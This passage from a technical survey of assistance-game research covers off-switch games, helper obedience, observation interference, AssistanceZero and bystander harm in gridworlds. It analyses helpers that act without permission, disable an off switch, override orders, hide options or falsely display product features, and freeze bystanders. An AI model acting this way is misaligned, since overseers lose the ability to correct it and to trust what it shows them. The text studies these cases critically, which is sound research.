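$$M = \langle S, \{A_P, A_H\}, T, \{\Theta, R\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle$$

*S* is the set of states, $A_P$ and $A_H$ are the actions available to the patron and the helper, *T* gives the probability of each next state, and γ is the discount factor. Θ is the set of possible values of the reward parameter θ. Both players know $P_0$, the probability distribution over the starting state and θ. At each step, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward $R(s, a_P, a_H; \theta)$. A solution is the pair of policies with the highest expected return, which the two could achieve by agreeing on a plan before the patron learned θ.

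Without such an agreement, a shared reward doesn't prevent conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a paperclip is worth θ to the patron and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The patron makes two items while the helper watches, and then the helper makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. A patron that ignores the helper makes two paperclips. If the helper assumes the patron chose this way, and all values of θ were equally likely beforehand, it estimates θ at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips. These are worth 46.8 to the patron, while 50 of each would have been worth 50. The helper therefore conflicts with the patron's objectives, in the sense that it produces less value for the patron than a helper that ignores the patron's choice and always makes 50 of each.

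The patron could have prevented this by making one paperclip and one staple. That would have lost it 0.04 on its own items but led the helper to make 50 of each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, acting as if the helper weren't there is not the patron's best policy. But to teach well, the patron has to know how the helper will interpret its moves. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac note that the patron's best move generally depends on what the helper currently believes. In the model, the patron can work this out because both players know the helper's prior, but few real users know their assistant's prior. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the two instead play repeatedly and each learns a near-optimal policy, but this requires the patron to follow a learning algorithm too.

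### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of deference to a single decision. The helper is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the patron, *U*. It can act without asking the patron, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait for the patron to either allow it or switch the helper off.

Suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. A perfectly rational patron allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the patron makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, it blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and deferring is worth

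$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

This equals 2 when *e* is 0.4. A helper whose patron errs more often than that does better on average by acting without permission.

If the action is good with probability *p*, at least one half, the same calculation shows that deferring beats acting by 10(1 − *p* − *e*). The helper should therefore defer exactly when the patron is less likely to be wrong than the helper is. This rule depends on the gain and the loss being the same size, but it explains why the helper's confidence matters so much. A helper that is 95% sure the action is good should defer only to a patron that errs less than 5% of the time.

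If the patron is perfectly rational, the helper never loses by deferring, whatever it believes about *U*, and it strictly gains if it thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. It gains because the patron's choice depends on *U*. The helper would have no reason to wait for a random lightning strike that might switch it off, because the strike would carry no information about the action.

For a patron that sometimes errs, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the helper's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the better of the other two options is then

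$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the patron allows an action worth *U*, and $\pi'(U)$ is its slope, which measures how strongly the patron responds to the action's value. *C* is the event that the patron overrules the helper's best guess. The first term grows with the helper's uncertainty, and the second with the strength of its opinion. The paper's example of the second term outweighing the first is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when it should stop, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

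An overconfident car reasons the same way about an adult. Suppose the action in the earlier example is good 60% of the time, but the helper believes it is good 95% of the time, and the patron errs 10% of the time. The helper calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 8.5, so it acts, even though acting is actually worth 2 and deferring is worth 5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that making a helper more uncertain than the evidence justifies, so that it always defers, lowers the value it produces. A helper that is too unsure of what the patron wants can't tell which action to propose, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. But some uncertainty is necessary, as *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows for a version of the problem in which the patron first sends a signal about its preferences. The paper proves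 that a helper with an imperfectly rational patron will leave the switch alone only if it is still uncertain after the signal.

The game also assumes that the patron's decision is the helper's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a helper with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needs from that source, and then decide for itself.

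### Obeying an imperfect patron

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a patron that gives an order at every step and a helper that chooses whether to follow it. An action's reward is a weighted sum of its features, and only the patron knows the weights. The helper estimates the weights from all the orders so far and takes the action with the highest estimated reward.

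An obedient helper repeats every mistake in the patron's judgment. Milli and colleagues prove that a helper with a correct model never does worse on average than an obedient one, and that it does better unless the patron is perfectly rational. As its estimates of the patron's preferences improve, it comes to follow only the orders that are best for the patron. It eventually gains more from disobeying patrons that make more mistakes, but this takes longer because their orders are noisier evidence of what they want.

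These proofs require the helper's list of features to include everything the patron cares about. Suppose three routes home take 10, 20 and 30 minutes, and the helper describes routes only by their length. It allows for patrons that hate long drives and patrons that love them, but the 20-minute route isn't best for either. If the patron orders that route because it passes a pharmacy, the helper treats the order as a mistake and never follows it, however often the patron repeats it.

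In simulations with 10 actions per step, Milli and colleagues found that a helper could earn less than an obedient one if it lacked features the patron cared about. Irrelevant extra features reduced earnings much less. A helper that also tracked the colour of road signs, for example, would learn more slowly and obey more often while learning, but would still earn more than the obedient one. They conclude that designers who are unsure what patrons care about should give the helper too many features rather than too few.

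They also propose a way for the helper to notice that its list of features is incomplete. The test is for a helper that has no prior opinion about the weights and picks those that make the patron's orders most likely. Such a helper will follow any first order that is best under at least one set of weights. So the helper obeys for an initial period, ten orders in the simulations, and checks whether it would have followed each order had that order come first. If too many orders fail this check, the list is probably incomplete and the helper stays obedient. This helper did better than one without the test when features were missing, and about as well when none were.

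But the test can miss a gap. If the patron can choose only between the 10-minute and 20-minute routes, each is best for some weight on length, so neither order looks impossible and the helper never learns about the pharmacy. Instead, it will conclude that the patron likes driving, and may choose a long route when the patron is in a hurry.

A helper can also misjudge how often the patron errs. Under this model, the error rate affects the choices of the theoretically best helper but not those of the helper with no prior. Milli and colleagues see this as a reason to prefer the simpler helper in practice, since nobody knows a real person's true error rate.

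### Hiding information from the patron

Deferring is useful only if the patron can see what it is deciding about, and the helper often influences what the patron sees. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies assistance games in which neither player sees everything. It defines a helper as *interfering* with the patron's observations when the helper takes an action that gives the patron less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the reward.

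When the helper has no information that the patron lacks, it never needs to interfere with a patron that plays optimally. In one example, the helper installs software on a remote machine, which succeeds half the time, and the patron then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. A patron that can't see whether the installation worked does best to skip the experiment, and gets 0. The optimal helper switches on error logging first, which raises the expected reward to 0.5.

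Emmons and colleagues identify three situations in which the best helper hides something. In one, the helper knows something it can't tell the patron. For example, the patron may be choosing from a list of versions of a software package when only the helper knows which ones work with the patron's other software. If one of four versions is compatible, a patron choosing at random picks it a quarter of the time. If the helper removes the other three from the list, the patron always picks it. A patron that knows the helper's rule also learns more from the short list than from the full one, even though each deletion removes information when considered alone. A helper that can send messages freely doesn't need to hide versions for this reason, because it can tell the patron which one to install.

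Their simulated shopping game shows the trade-off when each player has part of the information. Each of five products is worth the sum of two scores between 0 and 1. The patron sees one score for every product, while the helper sees the other score for some of them and can hide products. The average payoffs below assume that the patron always picks the product with the highest score it can see and that the helper knows all five of its scores.

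| Products hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 1.33 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.33 |

The helper does best to hide the two or three products it scores lowest. Hiding four leaves the patron no choice and does no better than hiding none. But in the simulations, hiding four worked best when the patron chose almost at random, and the helper had no reason to hide anything when it had no scores of its own.

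The helper may also interfere in order to learn what the patron wants. Suppose the patron has to pick one of two computers, which have different brands of ordinary processor and no graphics processor. Picking its preferred brand is worth 1 to the patron. Later the helper will choose for the patron between a computer with a graphics processor and one without, where the right choice is worth 10. If the helper displays the first two computers accurately, the patron gets 1 now and the helper later guesses right half the time, for an expected total of 6. If the helper falsely displays one of them as having a graphics processor, the patron picks the right brand only half the time but reveals whether it wants a graphics processor. The helper then makes the right choice later, for an expected total of 10.5. The helper doesn't need to do this if the patron can state its preference.

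The remaining reason is that the patron makes mistakes. Suppose the patron must choose between two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A manual page gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. A Boltzmann-rational patron earns 3.86 on average with the manual and about 3.93 with the summary. If the patron learns from the manual that the difference is only 1, it picks the wrong setting 27% of the time. With the summary, it expects a difference of 4 and picks the wrong setting 2% of the time.

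The result in this example follows from the assumption that people choose carelessly when they know that little is at stake. Emmons and colleagues attribute it to a long manual being easier to misread, but their calculation does not include the manual's length. A patron that has just read which setting is better would probably choose it even when little is at stake, so the example is weak support for hiding manuals from people. The summary also slightly lowers the payoff when the better setting is worth 7, from 6.99 to 6.87.

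By the definition of conflict used so far, this hiding does not conflict with the patron's objectives, because the patron's expected return is higher than if the helper showed everything. It can conflict with them if the reference policy is instead to explain the options. Telling the patron which versions are compatible works as well as deleting the others, and works better if the patron wants an incompatible version for a reason the helper doesn't know. Emmons and colleagues reply that some interference may still be worthwhile, because messages take the patron time and effort and the two sides may misunderstand each other. But a helper that hides options because its model is wrong also hides the evidence the patron would need to correct it.

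### Building a house together

These results come from games small enough to solve on paper. *AssistanceZero* tests whether a helper can be useful in a much larger assistance game, helping the patron build a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. The helper can't see the plan for the house, which is one of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Earlier studies had fewer than 20 possible goals. Both players gain a point for each block that either of them correctly places or removes, and lose one for each mistake.

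PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, mostly failed, and even its best version built only 7% of the house. Early in training, nearly every block the helper places is wrong, so it learns to build almost nothing. The researchers tried rewarding the helper only for its own blocks, but warned that this could be dangerous because such a helper gains by stopping the patron from placing blocks so that it can place them itself.

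AssistanceZero predicts the patron's plan separately from choosing how to act on it. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by simulating possible sequences of moves. AlphaZero can do this because it is given the rules, including what counts as a win. The helper isn't given the plan or the patron's next action, so a neural network predicts both. For the plan, the network estimates the probability of each type of block in each cell. The helper then searches for the action with the best expected result across these predictions.

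The helper trains with a simulated patron. Programs that plan well built much faster than people do, and programs that only imitated people built too slowly, so the researchers combined the two, using recordings of five people. They then compared the helper with two others modelled on how companies train language models. Both learned to predict the patron's next actions, as a code-completion tool does, and one was then trained further to imitate an expert human helper. The table gives averages with the simulated patron.

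| Helper | House completed | Patron's actions | Built by helper |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the patron | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also imitates an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero saved the patron about a quarter of its actions, and the other two saved almost none. The comparison leaves out training on people's ratings, a stage companies use for language models, because the researchers found it hard to apply to a game where most of a helper's actions are movement.

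In one study, human participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating helper, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating helper's at 1.7 and the expert human's at 4.0. They also placed and removed significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

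The helper's handling of corrections impressed participants most. When a person removed one or two wrong blocks, the helper often removed the others like them. Nobody programmed it to defer in this way. It treats the correction as evidence about the plan, much as the helper in the off-switch game treats the switch. But anyone can remove a misplaced block, so a wrong guess does little damage, and the participants all had a fixed plan to follow. The study therefore provides little evidence about a patron that orders something harmful to itself.

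### Overriding a patron for its own good

*Paternalism* is interfering with someone's choice, against their will, for their own benefit. Philosophers commonly distinguish between interfering with the means people choose, when those means would defeat their own ends, and interfering with the ends themselves. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), argued against paternalism but allowed that a bystander may seize someone about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn them. The person doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping them serves their own aim. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the person and let them decide.

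Young children distinguish between a request and its purpose. In *When Kids Know Better*, Martin and Olson (2013) had an adult ask three-year-olds for a specific object that wouldn't work, such as a broken cup for pouring water. The children often handed over a working one instead. A helper that gave the adult the broken cup would have followed the request without helping the adult pour the water.

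The case for letting artificial helpers do the same is that patrons make mistakes, and an obedient helper carries them all out. The cup is an easy example because the helper knows the adult's purpose and a fact the adult has apparently missed, and the adult can still refuse the cup. The pharmacy route looks the same to a helper with an incomplete model. Both patrons ask for something that seems to defeat their own purpose, but the patron who wants the pharmacy route has a purpose the helper has never considered. A helper that overrides apparent mistakes will therefore sometimes override good decisions, and it will be most confident when its model is least complete.

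People may also value making their own decisions. If deciding for itself is worth 1 to the patron in the off-switch example, deferring is worth 7 − 10*e*, and the helper should defer as long as the patron errs less than half the time, rather than less than 40% of the time. An assistance game can include this value in the shared reward, but the designer has to think of it. If the helper always catches the patron's mistakes, the patron may also never learn to avoid them.

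Warning the patron, as Mill proposed, is often better than either obeying or overriding it. Suppose the patron would err half the time without advice, so that deferring is worth 1 and acting at once is worth 2. If a warning reduces the error rate to 20%, deferring is then worth 4, or 3 after subtracting 1 for the patron's time and attention. The helper also learns from the reply, since a patron that repeats its order after hearing the objection is probably not making the mistake the helper suspected. Overriding has the strongest justification when the patron wouldn't understand a warning, as with a toddler, or when there is no time for one, as at the unsafe bridge, provided that the helper is right about the bridge.

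## What happens when a third party shares the world?

The off-switch game and the other assistance games described so far have two players. But a robot that serves a nurse also works around patients, visitors and other staff, who never gave it an order and may not want what the nurse wants. The robot may harm these people while doing its job well if it ignores them, but taking them into account will sometimes mean doing less for the nurse.

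### Helping the patron at a bystander's expense

Yang and colleagues study how a helper can harm people it doesn't serve, in work first published as *When Empowerment Disempowers* and revised in 2026. Their test suite, Disempower-Grid, adds a bystander to gridworlds like the one in which Du and colleagues' helper moved blocks. The patron (their "user") and the bystander each get a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal. Both can stand on the same goal cell, so both can succeed. But they can't walk through each other, and only the helper can move the boxes.

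To decide whether the helper has harmed the bystander, Yang and colleagues compare it with a helper that acts at random:

$$J_B^E(\pi_H) < J_B^E(\pi_{\text{rand}})$$

Here $J_B^E$ is the bystander's expected total empowerment (its influence over where it ends up), with later steps discounted. When the inequality holds, the helper *disempowers* the bystander. This definition resembles the earlier one of conflict, with the bystander in place of the patron and empowerment in place of reward. Because it uses empowerment, a bystander can count as disempowered when a box shuts it out of cells it never meant to visit. It therefore matters that the bystander's reward can also fall, as it did in the examples that Yang and colleagues built by hand.

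To see when local tradeoffs (actions that empower the patron at the bystander's expense) add up to disempowerment, let $A_B(s,a)$ be the effect on the bystander's future empowerment if the helper takes action *a* once in state *s* and then acts at random, compared with acting at random throughout. A standard identity in reinforcement learning gives

$$J_B^E(\pi_H) - J_B^E(\pi_{\text{rand}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t A_B(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

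The helper disempowers the bystander exactly when the expected discounted sum of its actions' effects on the bystander is negative. Ignoring discounting, a helper whose three actions have effects of −6, +1 and +2 disempowers the bystander, even though two of them helped. The same rule applies to the patron. A helper that makes only local tradeoffs, actions that help the patron and hurt the bystander, therefore empowers the patron and disempowers the bystander, even if the two have perfectly compatible goals.

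How often a helper disempowers the bystander depends on the world's layout. Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a 5-by-5 grid. Their generator places walls at random, traps the patron behind boxes, and rejects any layout in which the bystander can't reach its goal, so only the patron starts out needing help. The table gives the percentage of layouts in which each helper disempowered the bystander.

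| What the helper can do | Maximises the patron's empowerment | Infers the patron's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Only push boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one of the hand-built examples, a helper that can push and pull shoves a box into a narrow hallway and leaves it there, which shuts the bystander in. This is a mistake rather than a trade-off, because the patron would have gained just as much if the helper had stepped aside without touching the box. The helper has no reason to pull the box back, since doing so does nothing for the patron.

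A helper that can only push boxes can't undo its moves. In one example, such a helper helped the patron less than the first helper did but harmed the bystander about as much, so limiting a helper's abilities doesn't necessarily make it safer. A helper that moves boxes from a distance has no body to block anyone with, but the boxes can still end up in a bystander's way. Yang and colleagues tried four measures of the patron's options in these examples, including discrete and entropic choice, and all of them led to disempowerment.

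The goal-inferring helper harmed the bystander more often than the helper that keeps the patron's options open in every row of the table. This is probably because keeping options open requires leaving space around the patron, which the bystander can also use. Once the goal-inferring helper has settled on a goal, it needs only one clear path and can leave the boxes anywhere else.

The gap is widest for helpers that can freeze the bystander in place for four steps. The patron can't walk through the bystander, so a moving bystander may step into the patron's path and delay it. Freezing the bystander somewhere off the path removes that risk. The helper faces no penalty for this and has little else to do once it has cleared the patron's way, so even a tiny gain for the patron is enough reason to freeze the bystander again and again. A helper that knew the patron's goal for certain would have the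 same reason.

Freezing is a less reliable way to raise empowerment. Yang and colleagues estimate the patron's empowerment by simulating futures in which everyone moves at random. A wandering bystander makes the results of the patron's moves harder to predict, so freezing it can raise the estimate, but a frozen bystander can also block a passage. In the hand-built example, the empowerment-maximiser did learn to freeze the bystander, and froze it more often as training went on.

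The random baseline may also make the 27% look better than it should, because a random helper that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. If freezing were one of ten possible actions, a random helper would use it at least once in any four steps about 34% of the time. The trained helper would then be compared with one that already kept the bystander stuck for about a third of the time. Comparing it with no helper at all would be a stricter test.

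### Counting both people's options

One remedy is for the helper to maximise the sum of the two people's empowerment, $J_P^E + J_B^E$. Yang and colleagues tested this objective, which they call *joint empowerment*, on 110 layouts with a helper that can push and pull.

The helper that maximised only the patron's empowerment had disempowered the bystander in 106 of these 110 layouts. This 96% rate is more than twice the 43% in the table because the 110 layouts are all variations on one hand-built map, which has a narrow hallway that a box can block. Yang and colleagues kept the map's walls, boxes and starting positions, and moved only the goals and the keys that people have to fetch first. The helper's objective doesn't include goals, so moving them doesn't change its reason for blocking the hallway. The four exceptions all had a goal in the hallway, which stopped the helper from pushing the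 box there.

The test for harm also differed, counting any layout in which the patron's empowerment rose during training while the bystander's fell, even slightly. The 106 cases are therefore more like one result repeated 106 times than an estimate of how common the problem is.

The joint-empowerment helper raised the bystander's empowerment in about half of those 106 layouts and had no significant effect on it in the rest. The reported share is 52%, but an appendix to the first version counts 51 layouts with an increase and 55 without, which would make it 48%. Where the bystander's empowerment rose, it ended only about 2% above its level with a random helper. But the bystander's reward was significantly higher than with the helper that ignored it, and the patron's reward was significantly lower.

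Whether the joint helper conflicts with the patron's objectives again depends on the reference policy. In the original hand-built layout, it left the patron significantly better off than a random helper did, but worse off than a helper that served only the patron. Yang and colleagues suggest that accepting this loss may fit society's values better, and they leave open whose interests the helper should serve.

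The patron's loss may have been avoidable. In the same layout, the helper could have spared the bystander by stepping aside, without taking anything from the patron. Perhaps the joint helper found a policy that gave the bystander more empowerment than it took from the patron, or perhaps it hadn't finished learning. If the first explanation is right, a smaller weight on the bystander would help, because the helper would still have a reason to leave the hallway open but less reason to reduce the patron's options.

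### The caring coefficient

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, make this weight explicit. Their acting agent carries out a task, and other agents use the same place afterwards. The agent has no patron in the original experiments, so here its own task stands for the patron's objective, as if the patron had sent it on an errand. The agents that come later are bystanders. Without discounting, the helper maximises

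$$\alpha_1 \sum_t r_t + \alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the errand and $V(s_{\text{end}})$ is the return that a later agent can expect from the state in which the helper leaves the world. The two weights are called *caring coefficients*. With $\alpha_1$ at 1 and $\alpha_2$ at 0, the helper ignores bystanders. With $\alpha_1$ at 0, it ignores the errand.

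The main experiment takes place in a gridworld with a locked factory. An agent has to collect wood and a hammer, fetch the only key, make a box in the factory and leave. Each step reduces its reward by 1. If it leaves with the key, the next agent can't make a box. It can instead leave the key in one of two storage places, and it can also carry extra wood and a second hammer to the factory for the next agent.

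With $\alpha_1$ at 1, the helper does such a favour when

$$\alpha_2 \times \text{benefit to the bystander} > \text{cost to the patron}$$

For example, if returning the key leaves the patron 1 worse off and the bystander 5 better off, the helper returns it when $\alpha_2$ is above 0.2. If carrying the materials leaves the patron 4 worse off and the bystander 3 better off, the helper carries them only when $\alpha_2$ is above 4/3. Returning the key raises the total for the two agents by 4, while carrying the materials lowers it by 1. When $\alpha_2$ is 1, the helper does every favour that helps the bystander more than it hurts the patron, and no others. When $\alpha_2$ is higher, the helper may also do favours that hurt the patron more than they help the bystander.

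In the experiment, as $\alpha_2$ increased from 0, the agent started returning the key, which reduced its own reward only slightly and helped the next agent a great deal. At higher values, it also carried materials, and the two agents' average reward fell.

In another version, both agents work at the same time and share the key. The preprint gives exact rewards for this case.

| Weight on the bystander | What the helper does | Patron's errand | Bystander | Total |
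|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the bystander use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

These thresholds fit the rule. Returning the key sets the served agent back by 1 and benefits the bystander by 90, so it requires a weight above 1/90, or about 0.011. Letting the bystander go first sets the served agent back by 8 and benefits the bystander by 8, so it requires a weight above 1. This leaves the total unchanged and only changes who has to wait.

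The tiny first threshold also depends on how the designers scored failure. A bystander that can't finish its box loses 100 points. If it lost only 20, returning the key would be worth 10 points instead of 90, and the threshold would rise to 0.1. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that different agents may measure their rewards on very different scales. Adjusting the weights could compensate, but a weight of 0.1 has no fixed meaning until someone decides how many of the bystander's points equal one of the patron's.

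### Caring about the right person in the right way

A helper can give a bystander's interests plenty of weight and still misjudge what the bystander needs. A year later, the conference version (Alizadeh Alamdari et al., 2022) compared three agents in a shared kitchen. The first ignores whoever comes next. The second, based on a later method by Krakovna and colleagues, preserves its own ability to do the next person's task. The third, the considerate agent, preserves the next person's ability to do that task. Each cell below gives the extra steps for the acting agent and then for the next person.

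| Task | Ignores others | Preserves its own abilities | Considerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 0, can't finish | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Peanut | 0, can't finish | 1, can't finish | 2, 0 |
| Salt | 0, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Cookies | 0, 0 | 1, −2 | 1, −2 |

In the salad task, the agent has to close the fridge so that the remaining ingredients don't spoil, and any agent that expects to cook again will do so. After cooking with peanuts, an agent that considers only its own abilities wipes the kitchen down, which takes one step, but the next person has an allergy and needs it disinfected, which takes two. In the salt task, the same agent is tall and puts the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter person takes longer to reach it. In the last task, both of the more careful agents turn on the oven for the next person, which saves that person two steps.

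Caring about one bystander can also hurt another. In a further gridworld, three agents walk to the same exit, and the shortest path crosses the second agent's garden. The second agent loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. If the acting agent gives the gardener no weight, it crosses the garden, and with a weight of 1 it walks around. With a weight of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too, even though the acting agent gives the third agent the same weight as itself. If the fence prevents one crossing, it is worth building only when the gardener's weight is above 2.5.

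Often the helper won't know who the bystander will be. In a mail-room grid, any of five people might need the key next, and they can enter different rooms. Two of them have access to the nearest storage place, four to a farther one, and all five to the most distant. The helper stored the key in the nearest place when the weight $\alpha_2$ was 1, the next when it was 5, and the most distant when it was 25. At a weight of 5, giving two more people access is worth two steps to the helper, while at a weight of 1 it is worth less than half a step.

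Averages like this one can leave a minority badly off, so Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also try two other helpers. One considers only the worst case. The other loses reward for making bystanders worse off than they were at the start but gains nothing for making them better off. In their example, six agents share a doll. The averaging helper leaves it near most of them, and the worst-case helper makes the longest walk as short as possible. The helper that counts only harm puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would lengthen one agent's walk.

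Counting only harm would also stop the helper in the factory from carrying extra materials, whatever weight it gives the bystander, because that takes the bystander above its starting level. The helper would still return the key. Counting only harm suits a helper with a patron, because most people would expect it not to damage a stranger's prospects but wouldn't expect it to run the stranger's errands. The helper still needs a weight, however. With a weight of 10, it would use up to ten of the patron's steps to save a bystander one.

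The caring term can also give the helper a reason never to finish, which could leave the patron waiting forever. The helper receives this term only on reaching a final state, so if later agents can expect negative returns, it can avoid a penalty by carrying on. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that the best policy does finish if every step carries a negative reward, there is no discounting, and finishing is possible. A designer who rewards the helper for working steadily would lose that guarantee.

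### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have a rule of the same form for deciding when costly help pays off. Hamilton's rule states that genes for helping a relative are likely to spread when

$$r B \ge C$$

where *B* is the benefit to the relative, *C* is the cost to the helper, and *r* is their relatedness, the probability that they share the same genes. Suppose a lioness can save her sister's starving cub with food that would otherwise go to her own healthy cub. If this saves one cub and costs her a quarter of a cub on average, then with *r* at 0.5 the rule favours sharing, since 0.5 is more than 0.25.

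Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply this to robots by replacing relatedness with a ratio of importance. If $w_P$ is the importance of the patron's task and $w_B$ that of the bystander's, the weight on the bystander is

$$r = \frac{w_B}{w_P}$$

Multiplying Hamilton's rule by $w_P$ gives $w_B B \ge w_P C$, so the helper does a favour only if it doesn't lower the total weighted by importance. In the factory, if the patron's task is ten times as important as the bystander's, the weight is 0.1 and the helper keeps the key, since 0.1 × 5 is less than 1. If the bystander's task is twice as important as the patron's, the weight is 2 and the helper carries the materials, since 2 × 3 is more than 4. Carrying them lowers the unweighted total by 1 but raises the weighted total. A weight above 4/3 is therefore excessive only if both tasks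 matter equally.

Genetic relatedness can't exceed 1, but a ratio of importance can be any positive number. In one simulation by Butler and Egerstedt, eight agents cross a shared space to reach their own goals, and each tends to push its neighbours away. One agent has an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1. The less important agents changed course to avoid delaying the most important one, and some of them temporarily moved away from their own goals. Butler and Egerstedt prove that if every agent follows the rule, the group's weighted total progress towards its goals is still positive, because progress by some agents makes up for any retreat by others. The proof assumes that any agent that affects another is also affected by it.

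The rule as Butler and Egerstedt apply it accounts only for the immediate effects of an action, so a robot might refuse a short detour that would save its neighbour a long wait later. They list planning ahead as future work. They also take the importance of each task as given. The ratio keeps the weights consistent, since if a helper gives the bystander a third of the patron's weight, the bystander's own helper should give the patron three times the bystander's weight. But someone still has to say how important each task is, and anyone who wants more help has a reason to exaggerate.

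### Several patrons who can misreport their wishes

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies this incentive in a game where the helper serves everyone. The helper maximises some combination of people's rewards, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person. It doesn't know these rewards, so it learns them by watching each person act.

In an assistance game with one patron, the patron has no reason to mislead the helper, because both want the same thing. With several patrons, the helper wants a compromise, but each patron wants its own preference met. Suppose one patron wants a room at 20°C, another wants it at 24°C, and the helper sets it to the average of their requests. If both are honest, they get 22°C. If the first asks for 16°C instead, the average is 20°C, exactly what it wants. In general, a patron can get its preferred temperature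 by asking for twice that temperature minus the other patron's request. The second patron can respond by asking for 28°C, which brings the average back to 22°C.

Fickinger and colleagues used the same method in a 5-by-6 gridworld. Two simulated people each demonstrated a path, and the helper inferred a single reward function from both paths and acted on it. The second person cared about two features of the cells, with weights of 0.9 and 1. When the first person cared only about one of these features, the second did best by demonstrating the path they preferred, but when the first cared only about a third feature, the second did better with a path they wouldn't otherwise have taken. People therefore have less reason to mislead the helper when their wishes are similar.

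A theorem about voting that the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 shows that this problem has no general solution. Fickinger and colleagues call a helper's rule *straightforward* if every patron has a way of acting that is best for it whatever the others do. They show that if the patrons care little enough about the demonstrations themselves, a rule without randomness is straightforward only if the helper has just two possible outcomes to choose between or one patron decides everything. Particular cases can still have a solution. If three patrons share a thermostat, the helper could choose the middle request, and no patron could bring the temperature closer to their own ideal by exaggerating. But the theorem covers preferences of every kind, and most choices don't lie along a single scale.

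The condition about demonstrations suggests that making patrons live with what they demonstrate would be a partial remedy. Suppose the first patron can ask for 16°C only by spending a day at that temperature, and its discomfort is the number of degrees from 20. If it is honest, it has no discomfort on the day of the demonstration but 2 degrees of discomfort on every later day. If it lies, it has 4 degrees of discomfort on that day and none afterwards. If the other patron is honest, lying benefits the first patron only when the helper will control the heating for more than two days. Fickinger and colleagues find that making patrons bear the discomfort of their demonstrations reduces the number of situations in which someone can gain by lying, but the incentive to lie returns when the helper acts for a long time on a short demonstration.

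Even honest patrons can lead the helper to a poor compromise, because it sees what they choose but not how much they care. If two patrons slightly prefer one option and a third strongly prefers another, the most common choice may not give the highest total reward. Fickinger and colleagues make patrons' rewards comparable by assuming that each patron's rewards over all the options add up to the same number. This puts everyone on the same scale by assumption, so someone who cares intensely about everything counts no more than someone who is nearly indifferent.

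Helping one patron among bystanders can be straightforward because the patron alone decides the goal. The helper then protects bystanders only if it values something about them that doesn't depend on what they ask for. Joint empowerment meets this condition because Yang and colleagues calculate both people's empowerment as if they moved at random, so neither can gain influence over the helper by pretending to want something else. For the same reason, the helper can't learn that a bystander has no use for a hallway, and it may give up some of the patron's reward to keep that hallway open.

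## Can help leave the patron worse off by changing how it behaves?

A patron doesn't have to misreport its wishes to get more out of a helper. It can also do less for itself and let the helper make up the difference. Most of the gridworld experiments exclude this, because the researchers froze the patron's policy, and so does the definition of conflict used so far, which puts the same $\pi_P$ on both sides. If the patron learns to expect help, the comparison becomes

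$$J_P(\pi_P^{H}, \pi_H) < J_P(\pi_P^{\text{ref}}, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi_P^{H}$ is how the patron behaves once it expects the helper, and $\pi_P^{\text{ref}}$ is how it would behave under the reference policy.

### Buchanan's game

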